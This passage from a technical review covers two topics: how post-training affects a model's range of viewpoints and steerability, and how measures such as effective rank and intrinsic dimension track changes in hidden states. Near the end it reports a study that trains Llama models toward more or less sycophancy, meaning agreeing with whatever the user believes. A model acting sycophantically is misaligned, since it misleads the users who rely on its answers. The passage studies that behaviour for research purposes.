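To check whether the chat answers had lost anything useful, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the content of each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. On 50 open-ended questions, base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. The result supports their argument, but it depends on how GPT-4 rates helpfulness. A blunt defence of one side could score poorly because it is one-sided, and leaving it out of the chat answer would then not count as a loss.

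An answer labelled "both" may also leave out much of the range of viewpoints. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints a model covers and how politically neutral it is, so a bland, centrist answer is a poor sign of Overton pluralism.

Longer answers also don't make chatbots as varied as other sources. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a test of 27 models on 155 topics, with 200 prompts per topic and about 70 million claims. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, provided at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search. The test compared the models with search, not with base models, so it does not show that post-training caused the gap.

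### Can the model still argue the other side?

Lake and colleagues' stance test used neutral questions, so it cannot distinguish model B, which argues either side on request, from model C, which does not. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this ability directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models towards one side of a disagreement and then asking them for the other.

Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family. For each dimension they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs, and measured three things:

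- the default: how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no perspective;
- steerability: how often it followed instructions to take each side, counting a question only if it followed both;
- recognition: how often it could identify which option matched a description of each side, again counting only questions where it got both right.

The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 on the test questions. The last column shows the same models after further training only on recognition questions.

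| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row default collapse. It can happen without a loss of steerability. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, default collapse was almost complete at every strength of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80% with a very strong penalty ($\beta = 2$) and fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$, which is within the usual range. Of these two models, only the one with the strong penalty could still do what model D does.

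Multiple-choice questions make the loss of viewpoints look larger than it is. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1 to argue against its trained side in its own words instead of choosing from a list, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. The model still argued mostly for the requested side, even though it almost never picked that side's option from a list.

The recovery in the last column suggests that training had not erased the opposing view. Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a small number of updates, and the model's default mostly stayed the same. The model may have failed to choose the right option because it didn't recognise it, but the recognition and steering prompts were worded almost identically, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. A second experiment weakens this explanation further, because training Llama-3.1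 towards one party's position on political survey questions lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

Disagreement among raters did little to preserve the minority view. The researchers trained reward models on labels that favoured one side on 100%, 75% or 55% of questions, then ran RLHF with a very weak KL penalty. Llama-3.1 chose the majority's side on 92%, 93% and 70% of test questions respectively. With the 75–25 split, the minority view was largely lost before RLHF began, because the reward models scored the majority's option higher on about 96% of test questions. With the 55–45 split, the reward models favoured the majority's option on only about two thirds of questions, close to the trained model's 70%. These RLHF percentages are less reliable than the SFT ones because the trained models often put less than half of their probability on the two answer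 letters that the researchers compared.

These results limit Lake and colleagues' argument but don't refute it. Llama 2 Chat had learned to present both sides, whereas Dierking and colleagues deliberately rewarded only one, so their experiment shows only what post-training can remove, which may not be typical. *Spectrum Tuning*, a 2026 paper by Sorensen and colleagues, found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks. Overton pluralism can therefore rise under the same kind of training that lowers steerability.

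Developers can also set the mix of viewpoints directly. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty with weight $\lambda$ for straying from a target distribution $q$ over perspectives. If RLHF alone would give perspective $s$ a share $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

With an RLHF split of 98–2 and a target of 50–50, setting $\lambda=\beta$ gives about 88–12, and $\lambda=9\beta$ gives about 60–40. Within each perspective, responses keep the relative probabilities that RLHF gave them. In two preliminary tests, a version of this method rewarded one side of one cultural dimension while moving the answers on another dimension closer to their target. The researchers have not yet shown whether it preserves steerability.

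### One reward model for people who disagree

Even a developer who cares only about average satisfaction has reason to worry about disagreement among users. RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single user. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this a "mythical user" and ask how well a model trained for that user serves the real ones.

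In the analysis, each person has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(y)-u(y')))$. With a larger $\gamma$, people choose the response with higher utility more reliably. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method can deliver as little as half the achievable average utility.

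Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons reveal little about how much people care. Take $\gamma=5$, and suppose that 9% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so every comparison comes out close to 50–50. Yet the minority's favourite has an average utility of about 0.09, against 0.04 for any other answer. With many answers to choose from and one comparison per user, no method can find the best one except by luck. The general lower bound is

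$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

or about 2.5 at $\gamma=5$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this bound. RLHF and DPO do worse, and with a KL constraint their distortion can grow exponentially in $\gamma$.

The exponential case needs an unusual dataset. Suppose that 97% of users value answer $a$ at 0.2, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while 3% value only $b$, at 1. If nearly all the comparisons are against $c$, then $b$ wins slightly more often than $a$, about 3.6% of the time versus 3.2%, and gets the higher reward. If the reference model almost never produces $c$, the KL constraint keeps $c$ rare, and RLHF selects $b$, with an average utility of 0.03, over $a$, with 0.19. A single reward model can therefore harm the majority, not only silence minorities.

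*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. Without the mismatch, RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The worst-case result is therefore a stronger warning about preference data written by other models than about RLHF itself.

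Serving people well may also require steering the model to each user, not just giving a representative mix of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users value only answer A and the other half only answer B. Any fixed mix of the two answers, even one that matches the population exactly, gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model given each user's type can achieve 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, conditioning on user groups cut the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

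### What a geometric measure would have to detect

On a yes-or-no question, distributional pluralism depends on how the model splits its probability between the answers, and that split depends on where the hidden state lies along $W_{\text{yes}}-W_{\text{no}}$. Training could turn a 60–40 split into 98–2 by adding the same vector to every hidden state, which would leave their covariance, and so their effective rank, unchanged. A useful measure would have to locate the hidden state along $W_{\text{yes}}-W_{\text{no}}$ and compare the resulting split with survey data.

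Steerability depends on how hidden states differ between two prompts. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the hidden states when a user asks for opposite sides, the measure must detect whether $h_a-h_b$ is still large enough, and in the right direction, to change the answer. A general collection of texts may contain no such pairs. Dierking and colleagues' checkpoints from recognition training would suit this test well, since steerability returned while the default stayed mostly on the trained side.

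Overton pluralism is harder to detect because it concerns which viewpoints the model includes across a whole response. Researchers usually compute effective rank on texts they supply, which can contain viewpoints the model would not have raised itself. To detect Overton pluralism, they would need hidden states from the model's own answers and a way to identify each viewpoint in them.

Effective rank doesn't show whether a lost dimension distinguished viewpoints or something else. If hidden states use 100 dimensions equally and training removes one, effective rank falls from 100 to 99, whether that dimension distinguished two political positions or two styles of punctuation.

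## Effective rank and other measures of hidden-state geometry

Effective rank describes how widely a model's hidden states spread out as it reads a fixed set of texts. Because the texts stay the same, a change between two checkpoints reflects a change in how the model processes them, regardless of any change in the text it generates. Other measures of spread can give conflicting results for the same hidden states, and all of these measures depend on choices researchers make before calculating them.

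### Building the measure

Li and colleagues calculate effective rank for language models in five steps:

1. Run the model on $M$ texts and record one hidden state for each, a vector of $d$ numbers. They use the last token's hidden state in the last layer.
2. Subtract the average hidden state from every vector, which is called centring. The vectors now describe only how the texts differ from one another.
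3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $F$ and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma = F^\top F/M$, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma$. Each is the variance along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum to get its share of the variance, $p_i$.
5. Take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

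$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each hold 25% of the variance, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.56. The ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variance, is 4 in both cases. Del Giudice (2020) explains this kind of measure as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance, so the hidden states in the second case are as spread out as if they varied equally along 2.56 dimensions.

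### From signal processing to RankMe

Roy and Vetterli proposed the measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Engineers in signal processing often need to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient-based methods can't use ordinary rank for this because it changes only in whole-number steps, but effective rank varies continuously between 1 and the ordinary rank.

Roy and Vetterli illustrated the difference between effective rank and ordinary rank with four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation $\rho$ and opposite variables have correlation $\rho^2$. The effective rank of their correlation matrix is 4 at $\rho = 0$, about 3.1 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$. The ordinary rank stays at 4 until $\rho$ reaches 1.

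*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applied effective rank to image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. Developers can train these encoders without labels, but they usually need labelled images to measure accuracy and find out which training run worked best. RankMe was meant to predict that accuracy without labels.

The reasoning starts from the linear classifier that usually sits on top of an encoder. If $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors, the classifier computes $ZW + \mathbf{1}b^\top$, and

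$$\mathrm{rank}(ZW + \mathbf{1}b^\top) \le \min(\mathrm{rank}(Z), \mathrm{rank}(W)) + 1$$

The classifier therefore cannot make up for dimensions that the encoder has lost. The researchers tested the idea on 110 models trained with five methods. Choosing training settings by the highest RankMe instead of using labelled ImageNet images lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

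Garrido and colleagues warned that high rank is necessary for good accuracy but does not guarantee it, and that RankMe should be used to compare only runs of the same training method. It is a weaker guide to accuracy across a mixed set of models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested 260 vision models on six datasets and found rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.46 between RankMe and the accuracy of a linear classifier. Part of the weakness may come from where they measured RankMe, because the original study used the output of an extra module that developers discard after training and public models rarely include.

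In language models, the relationship can reverse. Li and colleagues followed five Pythia models and one OLMo 2 model through pretraining and found that checkpoints with higher effective rank tended to score lower on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. A fall in effective rank is therefore not evidence of damage on its own. RankMe was also not designed to predict output diversity, since the encoders it was built for don't generate anything.

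The name RankMe now covers two formulas. Garrido and colleagues use the entropy of the singular values of the uncentred vectors, while Li and colleagues use the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so their shares are more even. For example, eigenvalue shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% become singular-value shares of about 47%, 18%, 18% and 18%, which raises RankMe from 2.56 to 3.58. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

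### Three other measures of spread

The participation ratio replaces the entropy with a sum of squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals 4 for four equal shares and about 1.92 for the uneven ones. Squaring the shares makes small ones nearly irrelevant, so it is never higher than effective rank and depends mostly on the few largest directions.

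The decay exponent describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when sorted from largest to smallest. Researchers assume that $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ and fit a straight line to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, where the slope is $-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has one-tenth the variance of the first. A larger $\alpha$ means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The estimate depends on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. Arputharaj and colleagues left out the nine largest and the smallest 10%, and still judged the exponent too unstable to use in their later analysis. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law did not hold for the outputs of their encoders' extra module.

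Anisotropy here means the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of different texts, without centring. It is near 1 when the hidden states all point in nearly the same direction. Embedding distance is 1 minus the same average, computed on response embeddings instead. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured an anisotropy of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A shared offset can produce either figure. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common vector and an individual one, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. The similarity is then 0.8 if the common vector is twice as long as the individual ones and 0.2 if it is half as long. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, instead call hidden states anisotropic when their eigenvalues are uneven.

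These measures can respond differently to the same change. Suppose, for example, that hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and a mean of zero, and that their eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The table shows how four changes would affect each measure. The decay exponent is fitted to the 10th through 1,000th eigenvalues.

| Change | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Decay exponent | Anisotropy |
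|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 48 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The 2,048 smallest directions vanish | 281 | 41 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All the eigenvalues fall more steeply | 21 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The largest eigenvalue grows 100-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Every hidden state gains the same vector | 431 | 48 | 1.0 | Above 0 |

When half the directions vanish, effective rank falls by about a third and the participation ratio by only about a seventh. When one direction grows, effective rank falls to about 2, even though the variance along every other direction is unchanged. The decay exponent distinguishes this case from a general steepening of the spectrum. Adding a common vector to every hidden state changes only anisotropy, because centring removes that vector before the other three measures are computed. *ECHO* traced a severe output collapse to this kind of shift.

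All the eigenvalue measures weight directions by their variance, which may differ from their importance to the model. Li and colleagues tested this by removing directions from the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B. Removing the ten highest-variance directions barely changed accuracy on SciQ, from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The result supports their conclusion that a measure should cover all the eigenvalues, not just the top few. But it is also a reason for caution about effective rank, which can fall sharply when a few dominant directions grow, even if the other directions still hold the information the model needs.

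### Intrinsic dimension

Eigenvalues describe spread along straight lines. If hidden states lay evenly around a circle, their effective rank would be 2, even though one number, the angle, would locate each point. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on such a curved shape.

Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbouring points. The TwoNN method takes the distance $r_1$ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest, and computes

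$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}$$

for $N$ points. In a space with many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is high. If the second neighbour is always 10% farther than the first, the estimate is about 10, and if it is 2% farther, about 50. A related method, GRIDE, uses more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth.

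Schulte and Rügamer argue that these methods do not measure the true intrinsic dimension of hidden states. They show that standard network layers can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, which means they cannot increase this dimension. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. A language model's possible inputs are also sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so its hidden states form a countable set, which has a true dimension of zero.

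The estimates may still be useful even if they measure something other than intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found that they rose and fell across layers much as the entropy of the eigenvalues did, and effective rank is computed from that entropy. If so, finding that both measures change together is weaker confirmation than their different formulas suggest. In Arputharaj and colleagues' comparison of vision models, estimated intrinsic dimension was the most reliable predictor of accuracy. Models with lower estimates tended to be more accurate on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76.

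### Choices that change the answer

The unembedding acts on the last layer's hidden states, so that layer is the natural place to look for a link with outputs. However, Schulte and Rügamer left it out of most of their plots because a final normalisation step drastically alters its vectors. This step rescales each vector to a standard size, which removes most of the differences in length that built up through earlier layers. Recording the last layer before normalisation can therefore give different eigenvalues from recording it after, even in the same model. A result from one layer also may not hold in others, though the rises and falls that Li and colleagues found during pretraining appeared throughout the network.

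The choice of tokens matters at least as much. Some estimates use the last token from each of many texts, and others use every token from a single text. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) report in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* that estimates of intrinsic dimension are typically around 40 with the first approach and around 10 with the second. Shuffling the words raised the dimension within a text in their experiments, while earlier work by Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the dimension across texts.

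Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the dimension within a text rises with the model's uncertainty. Across 2,244 texts, the logarithm of the intrinsic dimension of Llama's logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of its next-token predictions. Because this result compares different texts in one model, it doesn't show whether training that lowers a model's entropy also lowers the dimension of its hidden states on the same text.

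Skipping the centring step can make a shared offset look like a loss of dimensions. Suppose hidden states vary equally in four directions and all share an offset perpendicular to those directions, with a squared length four times their total variance. Their effective rank is 4 with centring. Without it, the offset counts as a fifth direction with 80% of the mean squared length, and the effective rank is about 2.2. Centring gives the better test of representation collapse, but researchers who also want to detect offsets need to record the average vector separately.

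Changing the input texts can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of Qwen3-8B's last-token hidden states for 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer. But the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition passages in only about 43. When the researchers matched the two sets at 25 final words each, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

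The cause was the estimate's use of 128 neighbours. Hidden states for the same final word tend to cluster together. With 43 prepositions, each word had about 230 passages on average, so a typical point's 128 nearest neighbours could all share its final word, and the estimate then described how one word varies with its context. With 2,600 nouns, each word had about four passages, and the estimate described how different words are arranged. Osman and colleagues calculated that, for $N$ passages and $k$ neighbours, the switch from the first case to the second begins at $N/k$ different words, or about 78 here. Experiments on eight models supported the formula.

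Effective rank uses no neighbours, so it has no such switch, but the mix of texts still affects the covariance matrix. Using the same texts for every checkpoint removes this source of error. Li and colleagues used 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. If each model were measured on its own responses instead, a fall in effective rank could simply reflect less varied text.

Too few texts also distort the result. After centring, $M$ texts can span at most $M-1$ dimensions, whatever the model does. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, report that all existing measures of overall dimensionality depend on sample size, and that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are small. For independent, normally distributed hidden states that vary equally in all $d$ dimensions, the measured participation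 ratio is approximately

$$\frac{d}{1+d/M}$$

With $d = 4096$, that is about 800 for 1,000 texts and about 3,200 for 15,000. The eigenvalues of real hidden states are much less even, so the error is usually smaller. Chun and colleagues propose a corrected estimator whose result did not change with sample size, including on the activations of a large language model.

Using the same number of texts for every checkpoint helps, but the remaining bias can differ between models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes two opposing errors in a study that averaged each token's hidden state over many contexts. Noise left in the averages spreads across all dimensions and raises the participation ratio. The variance that causes this noise differed by a factor of 700 between models trained from different random seeds. Small samples exaggerate the differences between eigenvalues, which lowers the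 ratio, especially in models whose true ratio is highest. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and calculate the covariance between them, because noise that is independent between the halves cancels on average.

These errors affect the level of a measure more than they affect a large trend in it. Li and colleagues varied the number, length and source of the texts and found the same phases of pretraining each time. A small difference between two checkpoints needs more support, such as repeated measurements on different samples of text.

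### Activations, weights and weight updates

Representation collapse concerns the rank of activations, the hidden states that a model computes from its inputs. This rank can be very different from the rank of the model's weight matrices. If a layer computes $h = Wx$ and its inputs have covariance $\Sigma_x$, its outputs have covariance $W\Sigma_x W^\top$. Even a full-rank $W$ produces hidden states along a single line if the inputs vary along a single line.

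The distinction matters because many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by freezing each original matrix $W_0$ and training a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so the update $BA$ has a rank of at most $r$, often 16 or so. It is tempting to conclude that the hidden states must become low-rank too. But the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, a standard inequality that Roy and Vetterli cite. Applying it to $W_0 = W - BA$ gives

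$$\mathrm{rank}(W) \ge \mathrm{rank}(W_0) - r$$

A full-rank matrix with 4,096 rows and columns still has a rank of at least 4,080 after a rank-16 update. If its inputs vary in all 4,096 dimensions, its outputs vary in at least 4,080.

Even a low-rank update can greatly change the effective rank. Suppose that $W_0$ passes its inputs through unchanged and the inputs vary equally in every dimension. A rank-1 update that stretches one direction 100-fold multiplies the variance there by 10,000. The ordinary rank of the outputs stays at 4,096, but their effective rank falls to about 20. A second rank-1 update that shrinks that direction by the same factor would return the effective rank to 4,096. The rank of an update therefore does not determine whether the effective rank of the hidden states will rise or fall, or by how much, so researchers have to measure the hidden states directly.

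## What post-training does to hidden-state geometry

Post-training can raise or lower effective rank. It rose and later fell in the Tülu models, and researchers have also reported falls in later layers and after repeated SFT. Only one report of a fall concerns preference fine-tuning, and it uses a different measure.

### One model from SFT to RLVR

Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1 8B, which Ai2 built from the base model Llama-3.1-8B through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. To get intermediate checkpoints for SFT and DPO, they reran both stages with Ai2's public code and settings. Effective rank rose steadily through SFT and DPO, then fell steadily through RLVR. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction at each stage, but this is weak confirmation because both measures are calculated from the same eigenvalues.

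The appendix specifies the 15,000 web passages only for the pretraining measurements, so it is unclear which texts the researchers used for this measurement. If they used the same passages for Tülu, the result describes how the model represents ordinary web text and would miss a contraction that occurs only in conversations.

The same pattern of expansion and contraction appears in pretraining. Effective rank collapses briefly while the learning rate ramps up, grows two- to threefold, and then shrinks. In the Pythia models, predictions most closely matched short word sequences from the training data near the end of the expansion. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came during the contraction.

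Li and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining and SFT share. The contraction needed two conditions: some tokens had to be more common than others, and the hidden states had to have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. Without either one, effective rank kept rising. In this model, each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of hidden states changes in proportion to its current size:

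$$\dot{\sigma}_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ depends on how the remaining prediction errors line up with direction $i$. Effective rank falls only if the larger singular values also have larger $g_i$, because growth by the same proportion leaves their ratios unchanged. The same loss can therefore expand or contract hidden states. The theory does not predict which will happen during SFT, and it does not cover DPO or reinforcement learning.

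For DPO, Li and colleagues instead draw an analogy with contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder to give matching pictures similar vectors and other pictures different ones. Such training tends to raise the effective rank of the encoder's vectors. If $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO loss on one pair is

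$$-\log\sigma(\hat{r}_w-\hat{r}_l) = -\log\frac{e^{\hat{r}_w}}{e^{\hat{r}_w}+e^{\hat{r}_l}}$$

DPO's loss is exactly a standard contrastive loss with a single negative example, but its scores mean something different from an image encoder's. An image encoder's scores are similarities between vectors, so pushing the scores apart directly spreads the vectors. DPO's scores are log-probability ratios for whole responses, and a model could separate them by moving hidden states along only a few directions. The analogy also does not explain the rise during SFT, because SFT has no rejected responses. Li and colleagues did not test the analogy, for example by varying the number of rejected responses per prompt.

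They suspect that the expansion during SFT comes from memorising the training examples, which would make a model less robust on other data. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from various points in pretraining on about 161,000 dialogues from Anthropic. The checkpoints with more pretraining had higher effective rank. After SFT, they did better on held-out dialogues from the same source, but no better, or slightly worse, on a different dataset. Their win rate against models fine-tuned on that other dataset fell from 14% to 9%. However, the experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the amount of expansion during SFT, so it cannot show that the expansion caused the loss of robustness.

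For RLVR, the researchers compared the fall in rank with performance on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. They drew $N = 512$ responses to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If the model solves a problem in only 2 of 512 attempts, its pass@$k$ on that problem is 6% for $k = 16$ and 75% for $k = 256$, so pass@256 is much more sensitive to rare successes. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its DPO starting point at pass@16 but did worse at pass@256 than both that starting point and an earlier RLVR checkpoint. Training had made the model more likely to succeed within a few attempts but had removed some of its rare successes.

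Li and colleagues suggest that higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. Their evidence comes from one stage in which rank and pass@256 both fell, and they call their findings "primarily correlational". They did not report the same test for SFT and DPO, where rank rose. In Olmo 3, those two stages removed most of the output diversity.

### Reports of falling rank

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend. They trained small models in several stages, mostly with LoRA, and measured hidden states on 12,000 fixed prompts and responses covering six kinds of text, including mathematics, code and refusals. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They divided effective rank by the number of dimensions, so 1 is the maximum. The last column gives each checkpoint's score after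 brief training on a new task.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank ÷ dimensions | Anisotropy | Logit entropy | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Short general refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

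The table is evidence about repeated SFT, not preference fine-tuning, because none of these stages uses preferences. The paper describes another sequence that ends with DPO but gives no effective-rank figures for it. It also describes preference optimisation as increasing anisotropy, which can happen without any loss of dimensions.

The table is not well supported, even as evidence about SFT. It has no error bars, although the paper mentions three random seeds for the core runs, and it does not specify the layer. The paper refers to a package of code and settings but does not link to it. According to the text, the score on the target tasks rises at every stage, but the corresponding table shows a drop from 67.5 to 66.9 after code SFT.

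The effective ranks are also surprisingly high. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1,536 dimensions, so a ratio of 0.74 means an effective rank of about 1,140. If the eigenvalues fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratio would be only 0.15. For a power law to reach 0.74, its decay exponent must be just above 0.5, so the hundredth direction would still have almost a tenth of the variance of the first. Li and colleagues describe heavy-tailed power laws in language models, but one with an exponent near 0.5 would be very flat. Liu and colleagues publish no eigenvalues that would confirm such a slow decay.

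The paper's central claim is that a fall in rank predicts difficulty in learning later tasks. In the table, rank and the new-task score fall together, but logit entropy also falls and the amount of training rises. The paper describes a regression meant to separate these factors but reports no coefficients.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) gives a clearer example of falling rank. It compares three Qwen base models with their post-trained versions on artificial sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol well, a model must track the probability of each unseen state. After post-training, effective rank in the later half of the network was 12% to 19% lower, but simple probes could read the state probabilities from the hidden states almost as well as before ($R^2$ changed by at most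 0.05).

Those comparisons cover all of post-training at once, so they don't show whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning caused the fall. In the paper's controlled experiments with GRPO, effective rank fell in every run, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result for RLVR.

*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct report of contraction under preference fine-tuning. It tracks how quickly the small eigenvalues decay in each layer and treats faster decay as a sign that hidden states depend on fewer directions. In several model families trained with DPO, this contraction increased sharply in the last layers, often layers 21 to 30. The distributions over tokens at neighbouring layers also became more alike. The contraction conflicts with the Tülu measurements, in which the eigenvalues decayed more slowly after DPO.

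*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) suggests that hidden states expand into more dimensions after post-training. It uses sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct each hidden state from a small number of active features. After DPO, PPO, GRPO and SimPO (another preference method), the autoencoders needed two to three times as many training steps and ended with larger errors, which the paper interprets as the hidden states using more dimensions.

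However, the error can grow without a rise in effective rank. If every hidden state becomes 20% longer and the autoencoder's relative accuracy stays the same, the mean squared error rises by 44% while effective rank does not change. The measured increase in error was largest for two other preference methods, KTO and ORPO, on two of the models, yet the paper describes those methods as concentrating their changes in fewer directions. The autoencoder results show that hidden states became harder to compress into sparse features, but they do not establish that effective rank rose.

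### How far SFT and DPO move representations

Hidden states can move without changing how many dimensions they use. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such movement in Llama-3.1-8B for two behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). They picked out a few dozen units in its feed-forward layers whose activity best predicted each behaviour. They then found the main directions in which those units' activity varied and measured how far training had rotated them.

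The table gives the average angle between the base model's directions and the trained model's, where 0° means the directions are the same and 90° means they are perpendicular. Wang and colleagues trained separate models to show more or less of each behaviour.

| Training goal | SFT | DPO from the base model | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 28° | 4° | 36° |
| Less repetition | 26° | 7° | 35° |
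| More sycophancy | 25° | 10° | 29° |
| Less sycophancy | 22° | 10° | 31° |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the model's representation of a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing one. But their DPO runs may simply have changed behaviour less. On one of the paper's behaviour scores, the two models that DPO trained in opposite directions on sycophancy scored 0.37 and 0.34, while the two SFT models scored 0.89 and 0.44. A fair comparison would use DPO and SFT runs that changed behaviour by similar amounts.

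The last column shows that DPO after SFT left every model further from the base model than SFT alone had. DPO may therefore preserve the base model's directions only when it is applied directly to the base model, and most developers do not apply it that way. The angles do not show whether effective rank rose or fell, because the method compares the same number of directions in both models.

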